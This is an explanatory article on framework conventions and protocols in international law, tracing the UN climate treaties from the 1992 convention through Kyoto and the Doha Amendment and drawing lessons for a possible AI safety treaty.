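# Framework convention followed by protocols: the UN climate treaties as a template for an AI treaty

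## What a framework convention is and why it is proposed for AI

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets a goal, general duties and institutions for dealing with a shared problem, and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements, usually called protocols. The best-known example is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments later built on with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged governments at the UN General Assembly to consider, among other options, a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety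 Framework*, 2026) and to develop it within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and acceptance takes several steps that can stretch over years. Before talks start, governments have to settle who will take part and what they will discuss. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, lists some of the choices climate negotiators faced at this stage: whether to cover all greenhouse gases or only carbon dioxide, whether to aim for binding national targets or common policies, and whether to assign the task to industrialised countries or to all countries. Governments also argue over the forum. The climate talks began under the UN General Assembly rather than the UN's environment programme because developing countries wanted the talks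 closely linked to economic development.

Delegates then work through a draft, putting brackets around disputed passages and removing the brackets as objections are resolved. They decide mostly by consensus, meaning a text passes without a vote if no party formally objects. Any government can therefore block a text by objecting, but one that stays silent counts as agreeing. The wording becomes final when the text is adopted, either at a diplomatic conference or inside an existing international organisation.

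Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. States next sign the text to declare that they intend to join. A signatory should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties. A state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament, and becomes a party once the treaty is in force. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. The negotiators choose that number, and a lower number lets the treaty take effect sooner. A 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, would have needed 38 ratifications under the usual rule, but the parties set the number at 20.

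The UNFCCC secretariat's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996), written for the negotiators of what became the Kyoto Protocol, describes several ways parties can add to an existing treaty. An amendment changes the treaty's text and normally binds only the parties that ratify it. A protocol is a later treaty under the parent convention, with its own ratification and set of parties, and usually only parties to the parent convention may join. Annexes hold technical material, such as lists of endangered species or of wastes that ships may not dump at sea. Parties can often change an annex by majority vote. Under the 1946 whaling convention, for example, a three-quarters majority can change the catch rules, and the change binds every party that does not object within a set time.

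Under treaty law, it makes no difference whether states call an agreement a convention, a protocol or something else, as the UNFCCC secretariat pointed out. The 1967 refugee protocol, for example, is open to states that never joined the 1951 Refugee Convention. Annexes are not always binding either. In a 1991 protocol on air pollution, one annex is mandatory and three are recommendations.

The Conference of the Parties (COP), a regular meeting of all the parties, runs a convention and can adopt protocols, amendments and decisions. A secretariat handles the administration. Treaty-makers came to value such bodies after making treaties without them. Two early nature treaties, one for the Western Hemisphere (1940) and one for Africa (1968), had no institutions of their own, and lawyers came to call such treaties "sleeping treaties".

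A standing body can also fix flaws in a treaty after it is adopted. Gehring describes a 1985 protocol that required European states to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent by 1993 but set no rule for later years. The parties' executive body closed the gap by recording a "common understanding" that emissions must not rise again. But such decisions have limits. In 1994 the COP of the Basel Convention, which governs trade in hazardous waste, decided to ban exports from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. Some parties disputed that a decision was enough to impose the ban. The COP then adopted it as an amendment in 1995, but by August 2006 the amendment still lacked the ratifications it needed.

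### The framework convention and its alternatives

Framework conventions state the objectives of a regime, lay down broad commitments and create a general system of governance, while leaving specific targets to parallel or later agreements. Matz-Lück (2009) identified these common features in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, but found no fixed model. No rule of international law defines the term either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on treaties, dates from 1969, before the technique was established. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, builds on Matz-Lück's work and defines framework conventions as law-making treaties, generally with many parties, that begin a two-step process in which protocols later specify duties the first treaty left open. In a law-making treaty, as the term is used here, each party owes its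 duties whether or not the others perform theirs.

The clauses on objectives cover both the convention and everything that states later build on it. The commitments tend to be loose, typically obliging parties to take "measures" or "steps", or to develop policies and strategies, towards the objective, alone or together. These duties nonetheless legally bind a party from the day the convention enters into force for it, before any protocol exists. Further clauses create the organs, normally a COP and a secretariat, that coordinate the parties' work and organise the negotiation of protocols. Many ordinary treaties contain similar clauses, but negotiators leave a framework convention unfinished on purpose. Gehring calls this an "incomplete contract", a term from economics for a contract that leaves certain matters to later decision. Negotiators who create no standing body have to write something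 closer to a complete contract and foresee at the outset whatever the treaty will need to cover.

Under the piecemeal approach, states instead conclude separate treaties on single issues, without a common parent treaty. For AI, that might mean one treaty on autonomous weapons and another on safety tests for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such treaties can be precise from the start. For example, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons itself requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties of this type on weapons of mass destruction tend to have stronger implementation mechanisms than framework conventions do.

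States can also combine the two in a hybrid convention, which is a framework convention that already contains detailed duties on the points where states agree. The Basel Convention of 1989, for example, regulated the transport of hazardous waste in detail but deferred the question of who pays for damage, which a protocol addressed in 1999. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI.

### From air pollution to climate

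The technique developed in environmental law. An early version was the 1976 Barcelona Convention on pollution in the Mediterranean, an umbrella treaty that a state could join only if it also accepted substantive duties under a protocol. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution dropped that condition. The Nordic countries had spent more than a decade trying to get other governments to discuss pollution drifting across their borders, first with Britain alone, then in one European organisation after another. They succeeded in a UN forum that included both Cold War blocs as well as the United States and Canada. Governments there could not agree on meaningful cuts, but they agreed to cooperate, report, and set up a body for further negotiations.

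By 2007, that body had produced eight protocols that were in force under the 1979 convention, according to Gehring. The 1985 sulphur protocol required the same percentage cut from every country. A second, in 1994, gave each country its own emissions ceiling, based on how much acid deposition the affected land could bear. In the years between, countries jointly measured pollution through a European monitoring programme, which worked out how much each one exported and imported. Governments later used the results to divide up the cuts.

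States followed the same course on the ozone layer. In 1985 they could not agree to limit ozone-destroying chemicals, so the Vienna Convention contained little beyond institutions and duties to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. In 1992 disagreement again kept a binding commitment to stabilise carbon dioxide emissions out of the climate convention. It was the third major treaty in thirteen years in which governments set up institutions first because they could not agree on substantive obligations. Its negotiators had reason for optimism, since both earlier conventions had led to binding protocols.

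### The case for two stages

All these treaties face the problem of free-riding. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that cut nothing. In terms of narrow self-interest, each government does best if the others act and it does not, and if they all reason this way, nobody acts. The same problem arises with AI wherever a state that restrains its own developers accepts a commercial and military disadvantage while its rivals also benefit from the reduced risk.

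A framework convention does not remove that incentive, but it lets governments begin before they know how large the costs and benefits are. Research under the 1979 convention started before anyone could say where a given country's acid rain came from. The shared findings then changed what governments could plausibly argue. Gehring notes that it is hard for governments to refuse cuts once an agreed method has shown that their country sends pollution to its neighbours.

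Villalobos and Maas apply this reasoning to AI through the Collingridge dilemma: governments can steer a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it is hard to change. A framework convention keeps the choice of rules open, whereas a single detailed treaty rushed through now might lock in the wrong rules for decades, because treaties with many parties are hard to amend.

The standing forum is also useful in itself. Under the climate convention, governments have to compile inventories of their greenhouse gases and draw up national strategies, so officials in reluctant countries regularly have to deal with the subject and face questions from other states and domestic groups. Negotiators can also start on the next agreement before the convention enters into force, and in several cases they have. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer's point that a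 state that joins a COP gives up some of its freedom to pick its negotiating partners issue by issue, and in return all members know they will have a seat when the substantive rules are negotiated. Small states without their own frontier AI developers have an obvious interest in that guarantee.

Loose duties also make it easier for states to join. Wide membership early on matters because protocols are normally open only to parties to the parent convention. Villalobos and Maas fear that AI law will otherwise split between two blocs. In their scenario, the United States and its allies conclude a treaty on model safety that is mild enough to preserve their lead, while developing countries, perhaps with China's support, write another that emphasizes sharing the benefits of AI. A common convention could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the details to protocols.

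It is debatable whether one treaty should cover so much. Environmental law consists of more than 200 separate treaty systems, and Gehring sees this as a strength. In his view, linking issues helps when countries want different things and can exchange concessions, as in trade talks. When all countries need roughly the same measures and benefit roughly equally, linking issues mainly complicates the talks. By that test, AI looks more like trade than like protecting the ozone layer, because a few states have frontier developers and many others want access to what those developers make, so there is something to exchange. But Gehring also warns, based on the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, that very large packages are slow to negotiate and may fail altogether.

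### The case against

The obvious objection to a framework convention is that its protocols may take many years to follow. Villalobos and Maas note that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The two protocols to the 1992 biodiversity convention took ten and twenty-one years. The gap between the ozone treaties was only four months, however, so the two-stage form does not by itself cause long delays.

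States adopted the Kyoto Protocol only five years after the climate convention, a year less than it took to adopt the first sulphur protocol after the 1979 treaty. Most of the eleven years between the convention's entry into force and the protocol's went on ratification, which a stand-alone treaty would also have needed. This fits Matz-Lück's caution that protocols fall under the ordinary law of treaties and are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. But two stages require two rounds of ratification, and even one is slow for a technology that changes within months.

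Vague duties are a separate problem. Framework conventions usually set minimum duties, so an ambitious government may go further, but a reluctant one can treat the minimum as all that is expected of it. Having a treaty may also lead people to assume that someone is dealing with the problem. Villalobos and Maas, who on balance support a convention, concede that the dangers of AI may be more immediate than those of climate change or harder to repair, and they doubt that it is safe to start with general wording. Protocols can also leave states bound by different rules, since each state chooses which ones to ratify.

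Matz-Lück argues, as Villalobos and Maas report, that governments choose a framework convention when they cannot agree on rules. The same disagreement remains when talks on the protocol begin, so those talks will be long and difficult. Lawrence Susskind goes further. His *Environmental Diplomacy* (1994), cited by Gehring, called the convention-and-protocol approach fundamentally flawed, though Gehring thinks Susskind blames it for troubles that treaty systems have in general.

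If states use framework conventions mainly for their hardest problems, a poor record may reflect the problems more than the form of treaty. Governments that had refused binding cuts accepted them within six years on sulphur and within two years on ozone. By then, shared science had changed what they stood to lose, and on ozone so had substitutes for the harmful chemicals. The prospects for AI therefore depend a good deal on why governments disagree now. Better evidence about the risks may bring them closer if they are unsure how large those risks are, but it will help less if each mainly fears falling behind a rival.

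### The three climate treaties

The climate regime consists of a framework convention and two later treaties, each ratified separately. The second of the two is called an "agreement", but its relation to the convention is the same as a protocol's.

- **UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.** States adopted it on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. It contains the goal, the general duties and the standing bodies.
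- **Kyoto Protocol.** States adopted it on 11 December 1997, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005. It set binding emission targets for industrialised countries.
- **Paris Agreement.** States adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Each party writes its own climate plan and renews it every five years.

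## The first treaty: goal, general duties and standing bodies in the 1992 climate convention

The UN General Assembly took up climate change in 1988, at Malta's suggestion. That year, two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science. The panel's first report, in 1990, helped persuade the Assembly to open treaty talks. On 21 December 1990 the Assembly created a negotiating committee, open to every UN member, and asked it to finish a framework convention in time for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

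More than 140 states took part in the negotiations, according to Boisson de Chazournes's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Most industrialised countries favoured a treaty that would reduce emissions, but they disagreed on by how much. The United States agreed there should be a treaty but refused any obligation to cut emissions. Developing countries agreed on little except that the treaty must not hold back their economies. Oil exporters feared for their revenues, while small islands and low-lying coastal states formed an alliance because they feared rising seas.

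The committee met five times between February 1991 and February 1992 without settling these differences. It missed its first deadline and hastily called a further session in New York (Depledge, 2019, *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*). On the opening day, 30 April 1992, the chairman, Jean Ripert of France, put forward his own working papers, including the draft on commitments in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Completion of a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992). The committee adopted the convention on 9 May, and 154 states and the European Community signed it at Rio. The convention entered into force a little over 22 months after its adoption, 90 days after it received the fiftieth ratification it needed.

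### The objective and the principles

The convention (United Nations, 1992) has 26 articles and two annexes. Article 2 sets the "ultimate objective" of keeping greenhouse gas concentrations in the air stable and low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate, meaning dangerous disruption caused by people. The same objective applies to any later legal instrument the COP adopts.

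Article 2 does not specify what level is dangerous. In the early 1990s scientists could not yet tell what effects a given concentration of gases would have. Depledge points out that how much damage counts as dangerous is in any case a political question. As partial guidance, the article calls for stabilisation soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to remain secure and for economic development to continue sustainably. During the Kyoto negotiations the EU proposed a warming limit of 2°C, and small island states proposed a limit of 20 centimetres on sea-level rise, but the protocol only repeated the convention's objective. The parties did not adopt the 2°C limit until 2010.

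Negotiators of an AI convention would have a similar problem, since experts disagree about which capabilities make a model dangerous. The climate case suggests that they could adopt a goal without settling that disagreement. Without a number in the goal, the climate parties still decided in 1995 that developed countries had to do more, but they had no agreed way to calculate how much more.

Article 3 lists principles to guide the parties. The best known is "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries share the responsibility for protecting the climate, but what each should do depends on its part in causing the problem and on its means. According to the preamble, developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, so under Article 3 they should take the lead. Under another principle, precaution, parties should not use a lack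 of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action where damage could be serious or irreversible, although the action should be cost-effective. Negotiators argued most about the reference to cost.

The United States worked to limit the legal effect of these principles. The opening words of Article 3 therefore present them as guidance, as an incomplete list, and as applying only to parties rather than to all states. A footnote adds that article titles serve only to help the reader. The footnote matters because the word "principles" occurs only once in the operative text, as the title of Article 3.

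### What each party has to do

Article 4 contains the main duties. All parties must compile national inventories of the greenhouse gases they emit and of those that forests and other "sinks" remove. They must also run programmes to limit climate change and adapt to it, and cooperate on technology, research and education. These duties are binding, but each party may take its own priorities and circumstances into account, so it largely decides for itself how much to do. Developing countries have further latitude because, under Article 4, their performance will depend on whether developed countries supply money and technology, and ending poverty and developing their economies come first.

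The developed countries named in Annex I took on further duties. Each must adopt policies to limit its emissions and report on them in detail. The hardest question was whether these countries should also promise a result by a fixed date, and the negotiators split their answer between two subparagraphs. In one, the parties recognise that a return to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help. The other requires reports on policies "with the aim of returning" emissions to 1990 levels. Lawyers and governments broadly agree that, read together, the subparagraphs mean these countries should aim to bring their emissions in 2000 back to the 1990 level but are not legally bound to do so. Hecht describes the convention's language as carefully chosen but often contorted, and this passage fits that description.

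A few days before the committee adopted the text, a reporter asked Ripert why the draft contained no targets and timetables. "No government is in the position to guarantee levels of emissions," he replied, according to the U.S. Senate's record of its debate on the treaty, *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992). Some governments were willing to go further. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 15 December 1993* (1994) records that when the European Community signed, it reaffirmed its own goal of holding carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000.

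The richer countries, listed separately in Annex II, must also pay developing countries the "agreed full costs" of reporting and the "agreed full incremental costs" of other measures. An incremental cost is the extra cost of the cleaner option. If a wind farm costs more than a coal plant that would supply the same electricity, donors owe only the difference. Developing countries had wanted the word "full", while donors feared an open-ended commitment and preferred "agreed". The text uses both words, so a project needs approval before it receives money. Donors promised much less for adaptation, where they must only "assist" particularly vulnerable countries in meeting the costs.

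### The standing bodies and the reports

The COP meets every year unless it decides otherwise. It reviews how the parties carry out the convention, and it must periodically re-examine their obligations in light of new scientific and technological knowledge. It may also take any other action needed to achieve the convention's objective. This open mandate helped the parties take up subjects the convention does not mention, such as emissions from international aviation and shipping.

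Two subsidiary bodies of government experts, both open to all parties, prepare the COP's work. One advises on science and technology, and the other considers the parties' reports. The IPCC is a separate organisation, and the convention mentions it only once, in an article on interim arrangements. Some developing countries felt excluded from the panel at the time and did not want to recognise it officially. The secretariat, in Bonn, has mostly logistical formal duties, but Depledge writes that in practice it also advises the chairs of the negotiating bodies and steers the talks towards agreement.

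One of the worst disputes was over who would control the money. Developing countries wanted a new fund directly under the COP. Donors wanted to use the existing Global Environment Facility, whose voting system, like the World Bank's, favoured them. Article 11 therefore describes a financial mechanism without naming who will run it, and a later article assigns that role to the Facility on an interim basis, on the understanding that it would reform. The Facility adopted a more equal voting system in 1994. The parties created a second fund, the Green Climate Fund, only in 2010.

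Under Article 12, every party sends the COP an emissions inventory and a general description of what it is doing to carry out the convention. Annex I countries must add a detailed account of their policies and an estimate of how these affect emissions. Annex I countries had to submit their first reports within six months of joining. Developing countries had three years, which could start when they received funding, and the least developed countries could report when they chose.

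Article 12 also lets a party mark information as confidential, in which case the secretariat must combine it with other data before publishing it. Such a clause would matter more for AI, where much of the useful information consists of company secrets or bears on national security. It would also work less well when only a few companies train frontier models, because a combined figure would either reveal the secret or leave other governments with no information about the model that worries them.

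### How parties can change or extend the convention

Articles 15 to 17 provide three routes for changing or adding to the convention. To amend the convention itself, the parties must first try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority of those voting. Three-quarters of all parties must then ratify it. In 2019 the convention had 197 parties, so an amendment needed 148 ratifications. The parties had not amended the main text by then.

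Annexes are easier to change. The same majority can adopt a new annex or alter an old one, and the change applies after six months to every party that has not objected in writing. But Article 16 restricts annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material, so the parties could not use an annex to impose emission limits.

Article 17, a very short article on protocols, requires the secretariat to circulate a draft six months in advance and leaves each protocol to set its own conditions for entry into force. It does not specify how large a majority the COP needs to adopt a protocol.

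### What the US Senate was told in 1992

President George H. W. Bush signed the convention at Rio and asked for the Senate's consent on 8 September 1992 (Bush 1992, *Message to the Senate Transmitting the United Nations Framework Convention*). Consent requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted to know whether approving the framework would also mean approving whatever the COP built on it.

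*International Agreements on Climate Change* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) quotes the administration's answers. The administration said it would submit amendments to the Senate, but not changes to the lists of countries. Its treatment of a protocol would depend on the subject, but it expected to submit any protocol, including one with targets and timetables. The committee recorded its own view that the United States would need the Senate's consent to accept targets and timetables adopted by the COP. It said a president would also need that consent to reinterpret the existing aim as a binding target, because doing so would alter the "shared understanding" on which the Senate was voting.

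In the debate on 7 October, Senator Mitch McConnell said these assurances had removed his doubts. He had feared that a president would treat the aim as binding on the United States while developing countries remained free to increase their emissions. The committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell, supported the text as a first step and wanted negotiations on a protocol with targets to begin at once. Because the wording was loose, senators who opposed targets and senators who wanted them soon both voted for it.

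The understanding was not a formal condition of the Senate's consent, but the Congressional Research Service judged that any administration would run a risk by disregarding it. It allowed the United States to join early, but required a second two-thirds vote on anything with binding limits. The Senate would probably make the same demand of an AI convention. In that case, an easy vote on general duties would be weak evidence that a protocol restricting American developers could pass.

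### The fixed lists of countries

The negotiators considered sorting countries by national income, past emissions or emissions per person. They chose lists instead because lists were simple and spared them from judging which countries counted as developed. Annex I names the 1992 members of the OECD, plus Russia and other formerly communist countries in Europe. Annex II names only the OECD members. The convention never defines "developing country", so in practice the term has come to mean any party outside Annex I.

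The convention has no rule for moving a country into Annex I as it grows richer or pollutes more. Mexico and South Korea have joined the OECD since 1992 but stayed off the list. A review of the lists was due by the end of 1998, but any change needed the approval of the country concerned. Kazakhstan asked to join Annex I but did not find enough support, so it made a separate declaration accepting the same commitments.

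Leaving a list was even harder. Turkey was an OECD member in 1992 and was listed in both annexes, though it was much poorer than most other members. It refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II. It remained in Annex I, which made it ineligible for climate finance, and in 2018 it tried again to leave but failed.

These lists shaped the next treaty, the Kyoto Protocol. In 1995, before talks on the protocol had properly begun, the COP decided that it would contain no new commitments for countries outside Annex I. That decision angered many American politicians. At a hearing printed with the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Senator Chuck Hagel asked why the United States should accept binding cuts when nearly 130 other countries, including China, South Korea and Singapore,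 would not. The Paris Agreement later dropped the annexes and refers only to "developed" and "developing" countries.

Governments could have applied the principle of differentiated responsibilities by agreeing on a test and repeating it every few years, instead of using fixed lists. In an AI treaty, a list of the states with frontier developers could be out of date before the treaty entered into force. A test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would cover new states automatically, although the threshold would need regular revision.

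### The missing voting rule

Article 7 required the COP to adopt rules of procedure at its first session, including rules on voting. The parties could not agree on draft Rule 42, which would have set the majority needed for decisions of substance. Oil-exporting developing countries insisted on consensus for all such decisions. At every session since, the parties have applied the draft rules without Rule 42, so decisions of substance require consensus by default. Adopting a protocol also requires consensus, since Article 17 does not provide for a vote. The convention requires consensus to adopt the rules of procedure too, so a country that wants to keep its veto can block a majority voting rule.

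Because consensus has no formal definition, the chair of each meeting has to judge whether the parties have reached it. In 2009 a small group of countries objected to the Copenhagen Accord, a political deal that most other countries appeared willing to adopt, so the COP could only "take note" of it. The Congressional Research Service names Bolivia, Cuba, Sudan and Venezuela as objectors, while Depledge counts six. A year later, in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to a package with much of the same substance. The COP president ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the package adopted.

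Overriding an objection can disrupt later talks. In Doha in 2012 the chair pushed through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, and Russia, Belarus and Ukraine complained that they had asked to speak and been ignored. At the next session of the body that handles implementation, Russia demanded a debate on how the parties take decisions, and the dispute led to deadlock.

In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed amending the convention to specify voting majorities. Amendments are one of the few matters on which the parties may vote, so a three-quarters majority could in theory have adopted the proposal. But the parties have been reluctant to vote even where the rules permit it, and the proposal has made no progress.

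A voting rule would have had a limited effect on large emitters, because one that lost a vote on a protocol could still decline to ratify it. The United States did this with Kyoto, which it had helped adopt by consensus. Consensus gives the most extra power to countries whose participation is not essential, because it lets them block everyone else. Similarly, no majority could bind the United States or China to an AI protocol, but a voting rule would prevent a state with no frontier developers from blocking one that both wanted. Decisions made by majority vote also need not bind the states that opposed them. The UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 survey describes a marine pollution convention whose members can adopt measures by a three-quarters vote, but the measures are legally binding only on members that voted for them.

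### What the convention achieved by itself

Almost every country joined the convention, which had 192 ratifications by August 2008 and 197 parties by 2019. It required little of most of them and promised developing countries money, so the wide membership is better evidence of attractive terms than of a shared determination to cut emissions. Wide membership still had practical value. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, but it continued to take part in the COP because it remained a party to the convention.

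Governments could compare the inventories because the parties had to calculate them by common methods. Developed countries began reporting every year under a later COP decision. Developing countries had looser deadlines, so coverage of them was slower and thinner. In the first years, countries also tested market mechanisms, in which one country pays for emissions cuts in another. They carried out more than 150 such projects without earning any credit for them, and much of what they worked out about reporting went into the Kyoto rules.

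The convention produced results quickly as a forum, partly because its text set a deadline. Article 4 required the first COP to review whether developed countries' commitments were adequate. The COP met in Berlin in March 1995 and launched the negotiations that led to Kyoto. Article 4 also required a second review by the end of 1998, which never took place. Developing countries wanted to examine whether rich countries had kept their promises, while rich countries wanted to discuss the gap between existing commitments and the convention's objective. The item was still unresolved on the provisional agenda two decades later. The parties opened new rounds of negotiation in 2007 and 2011 without relying on any review clause.

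Nearly three years passed between the convention's adoption and the first COP. During that time, the negotiating committee held six more sessions, supported by an interim secretariat. An AI convention would need a similar interim arrangement, probably with more authority, because developers would release several generations of frontier models in such an interval.

The Annex I countries collectively met their emissions aim, emitting over 6 per cent less in 2000 than in 1990. The convention had little to do with this, because the fall came from the economic collapse of the formerly communist countries in the 1990s. Emissions in many of the other Annex I countries rose.

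## Binding targets by protocol: Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol gave each developed country a legally binding emissions target in place of the convention's loose aim. Governments negotiated the protocol in less than three years, but it took more than seven more years to enter into force. Its first targets covered 2008 to 2012.

### The Berlin Mandate

At its first session, in Berlin in 1995, the COP concluded that developed countries' duties under the convention were inadequate. In a decision called the Berlin Mandate, it opened talks on "a protocol or another legal instrument" for the years after 2000, to be completed by its third session in 1997. According to the official record of the Kyoto conference (UNFCCC 1998), Annex I countries were to agree on policies and on numerical limits for their emissions by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. Developing countries would keep their existing duties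 and receive no new ones.

Developing countries had insisted on that exemption. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* lists their reasons, which were also the basis for the convention's principle of differentiated responsibilities. The mandate did not specify how large the cuts would be. An alliance of small island states had proposed that industrialised countries cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but governments agreed only to consider the proposal, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996).

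With so few countries facing new duties, the negotiating group finished in eight sessions and met the deadline. But the exemption, which Article 10 repeats, later gave the protocol's American opponents their main argument.

### Choosing a legal form

The mandate left the legal form open, so the negotiators asked the secretariat how other treaties had dealt with the question, and it produced a survey of legal forms in 1996. An amendment to the convention would have needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, most of them developing countries with no new obligations, whereas a protocol could set its own conditions for entry into force.

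A protocol can have its own institutions or use those of its parent convention. The Montreal Protocol has its own meeting of the parties, its own funding and its own procedure for dealing with violations. The European air pollution protocols instead share the executive body of their parent convention, which includes states that never joined the protocol. The climate convention's secretariat suggested that sharing institutions would be more economical, and the Kyoto negotiators largely followed that advice. The COP doubles as the protocol's governing meeting, and the convention's secretariat and expert bodies serve both treaties. States that belong only to the convention may attend protocol business as observers but have no part in its decisions.

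The survey was less useful for dividing up the cuts. Few treaties had set different targets for different developed countries, and the secretariat found none that based targets directly on population or national income. The best precedent was the 1994 sulphur protocol, whose national ceilings required cuts of between 0 and 80 per cent. Its negotiators had calculated both the damage done where the sulphur landed and where cuts would cost least. Only the cost calculation was relevant to greenhouse gases, which have much the same effect wherever they come from. In the end, the Kyoto Protocol listed a percentage for each country without giving a formula.

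### National caps and tradable units

The list, Annex B, covers 38 countries and the European Community. The Community and its members accepted a target of 92 per cent of their 1990 emissions, the United States 93, and Japan and Canada 94. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand could stay at 100 per cent, while Norway (101), Australia (108) and Iceland (110) could increase their emissions. Together the targets were meant to bring developed countries' emissions at least 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Some formerly communist countries could use a different base year.

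The protocol turns each percentage into an allowance, which it calls an "assigned amount":

assigned amount = target percentage × base-year emissions × 5

Multiplying by five spreads the target over the period from 2008 to 2012, so a cold winter or an economic boom in one year does not put a country in breach. The allowance covers six gases or groups of gases, each converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

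A country could also add to its allowance in three ways. It could buy unused allowance from another country with a target (emissions trading). It could pay for a project that cut emissions in another developed country and receive units from that country's allowance (joint implementation). Or it could buy credits from projects in developing countries (the clean development mechanism).

Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and has a target of 92 per cent of that level. Its allowance for the five years is 0.92 × 100 × 5 = 460 million tonnes. It emits 96 million tonnes a year, or 480 million in total, which is 20 million over its allowance. It buys 12 million units from a country with a surplus and 8 million credits from projects in developing countries. Its allowance rises to 480 million and it complies, although it made only half of the cut at home.

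Buying 12 million units leaves the total allowance of all capped countries unchanged, because the seller's allowance falls by the same amount. The 8 million project credits raise that total, because the country hosting the project has no cap. The credits avoid increasing global emissions only if the project prevented 8 million tonnes that would otherwise have been emitted. The protocol therefore requires independent bodies to certify that reductions are "additional", but nobody can observe what would have happened without the project.

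The protocol also says that trading should only supplement action at home, but it doesn't specify how much a country may buy. A country that emits less than its allowance can keep the difference for later periods.

Emissions trading works because a tonne of greenhouse gas saved in one country makes up for a tonne emitted in another. An AI treaty could hardly include similar trading, since extra caution by one country's developers does not make a dangerous model in another country safer.

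### Entry into force without the United States

In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It stated that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but the United States could not ratify the protocol without the Senate's consent.

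The Berlin Mandate had already ruled out such commitments, so the treaty under negotiation at Kyoto did not meet the Senate's condition. American negotiators still accepted the target of 93 per cent. *The Economist* predicted that same week that the Senate would never approve the protocol, as Almer and Winkler (2015) recall in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and the George W. Bush administration withdrew American support in 2001.

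The protocol could still enter into force, but only just. Article 25 required ratification by at least 55 parties to the convention, including Annex I countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The rule prevented the protocol from starting with many members but few large emitters.

In the official table, the United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of those emissions, which left 63.9 per cent for the other Annex I countries. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also stayed out until 2007, reducing the available share to 61.8 per cent. Without Russia's 17.4 per cent, it would have been 44.4 per cent, well short of the threshold. Japan (8.5 per cent) and Germany (7.4 per cent) could each have blocked the protocol too, because the countries still willing to join exceeded the threshold by less than seven percentage points. Both ratified in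 2002, after which the protocol's entry into force depended on Russia.

Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005. Russia's target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level. Its emissions had fallen far below that level when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could meet the target without further cuts and had units to sell.

Before the protocol entered into force, the EU, Japan and Canada declared that they would treat their targets as binding even if Russia stayed out, according to *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011). The seven-year delay therefore did not postpone all action, but it left less than three years between the date the protocol took effect and the start of the first target period.

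The United States could not have blocked the protocol alone, because its share was below 45 per cent. In an AI treaty with a similar rule based on computing power, one country might well exceed 45 per cent and so hold a veto. The parties would also need to agree on figures for each country's computing power before ratification began. The Kyoto table covered only the 34 countries that had reported their emissions by the day governments adopted the protocol. Ukraine had a target but was missing from the table, so its ratification did not count towards the 55 per cent.

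### The Doha Amendment

The protocol had no targets for the years after 2012. It required the parties to begin considering new ones at least seven years before the first period ended, which meant by the end of 2005. They adopted the new targets in the Doha Amendment in December 2012, a few weeks before the existing ones expired. The amendment created a second period, from 2013 to 2020, with a collective target of cutting emissions to 18 per cent below the 1990 level (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, 2026).

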